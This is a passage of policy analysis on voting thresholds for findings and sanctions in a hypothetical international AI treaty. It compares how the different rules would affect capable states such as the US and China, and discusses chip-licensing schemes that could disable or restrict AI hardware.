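Suppose a finding needs eight votes, and a sanction also needs the votes of three capable states. If every member voted the same way on both, about 53% of findings against capable states would lead to sanctions, compared with 76% of findings against other states. The rule would still favour capable states, but only at the second step. Members would at least have a formal judgement that the breach happened, and an accused state could not block that judgement just by having two capable allies.

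Requiring ten votes for sanctions would treat everyone equally and, on average, would make sanctions against capable states less likely than the class requirement does. Some capable states might still prefer the class requirement, because it lets an accused state block a sanction with only two capable allies. Under this two-thirds rule, blocking a sanction takes six no votes, so the accused state needs five allies.

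The United States and China could therefore want different rules. The United States would find two defenders in a class with three of its allies more easily than five in the whole membership. China might find the five more easily, especially if it had close economic ties with many of the ten other states. A government's preference would depend on whether its supporters were in the class or among the other states, which the averages in the table leave out.

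Separate thresholds would have a drawback for both. An official finding could encourage other governments to act outside the treaty even if the vote on sanctions failed. The Netherlands, for instance, might stop exporting lithography machines to the state in breach. Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, a finding could also strengthen another party's case for sabotage or a military strike. Capable states would probably insist on a clause under which a finding alone authorises no punishment. This would limit the legal risk, but governments could still draw their own conclusions from the finding.

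*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an idea that would raise the threshold for sanctions even higher. AI chips could need a regularly renewed operating licence, which any one of a group of major states could sign. A country's chips would then be disabled only if every state in the group refused to sign. An accused state in the group could license its own chips and escape this sanction entirely. Even if its own signature didn't count, the sanction would work only if every other member refused to sign.

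The paper also describes a milder penalty. When a chip's approved rules expired, the chip could fall back on a basic set that allowed ordinary uses of AI but blocked the development of new frontier models. A capable state might give up its veto over this penalty more readily than over one that switched off its data centres, since its hospitals and businesses could keep using AI. But according to the paper, major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and the fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions of the chips. If the penalty lasted for a fixed period, after which the members had to vote again, it would do less harm to the accused state and give that state's allies another chance to end it.
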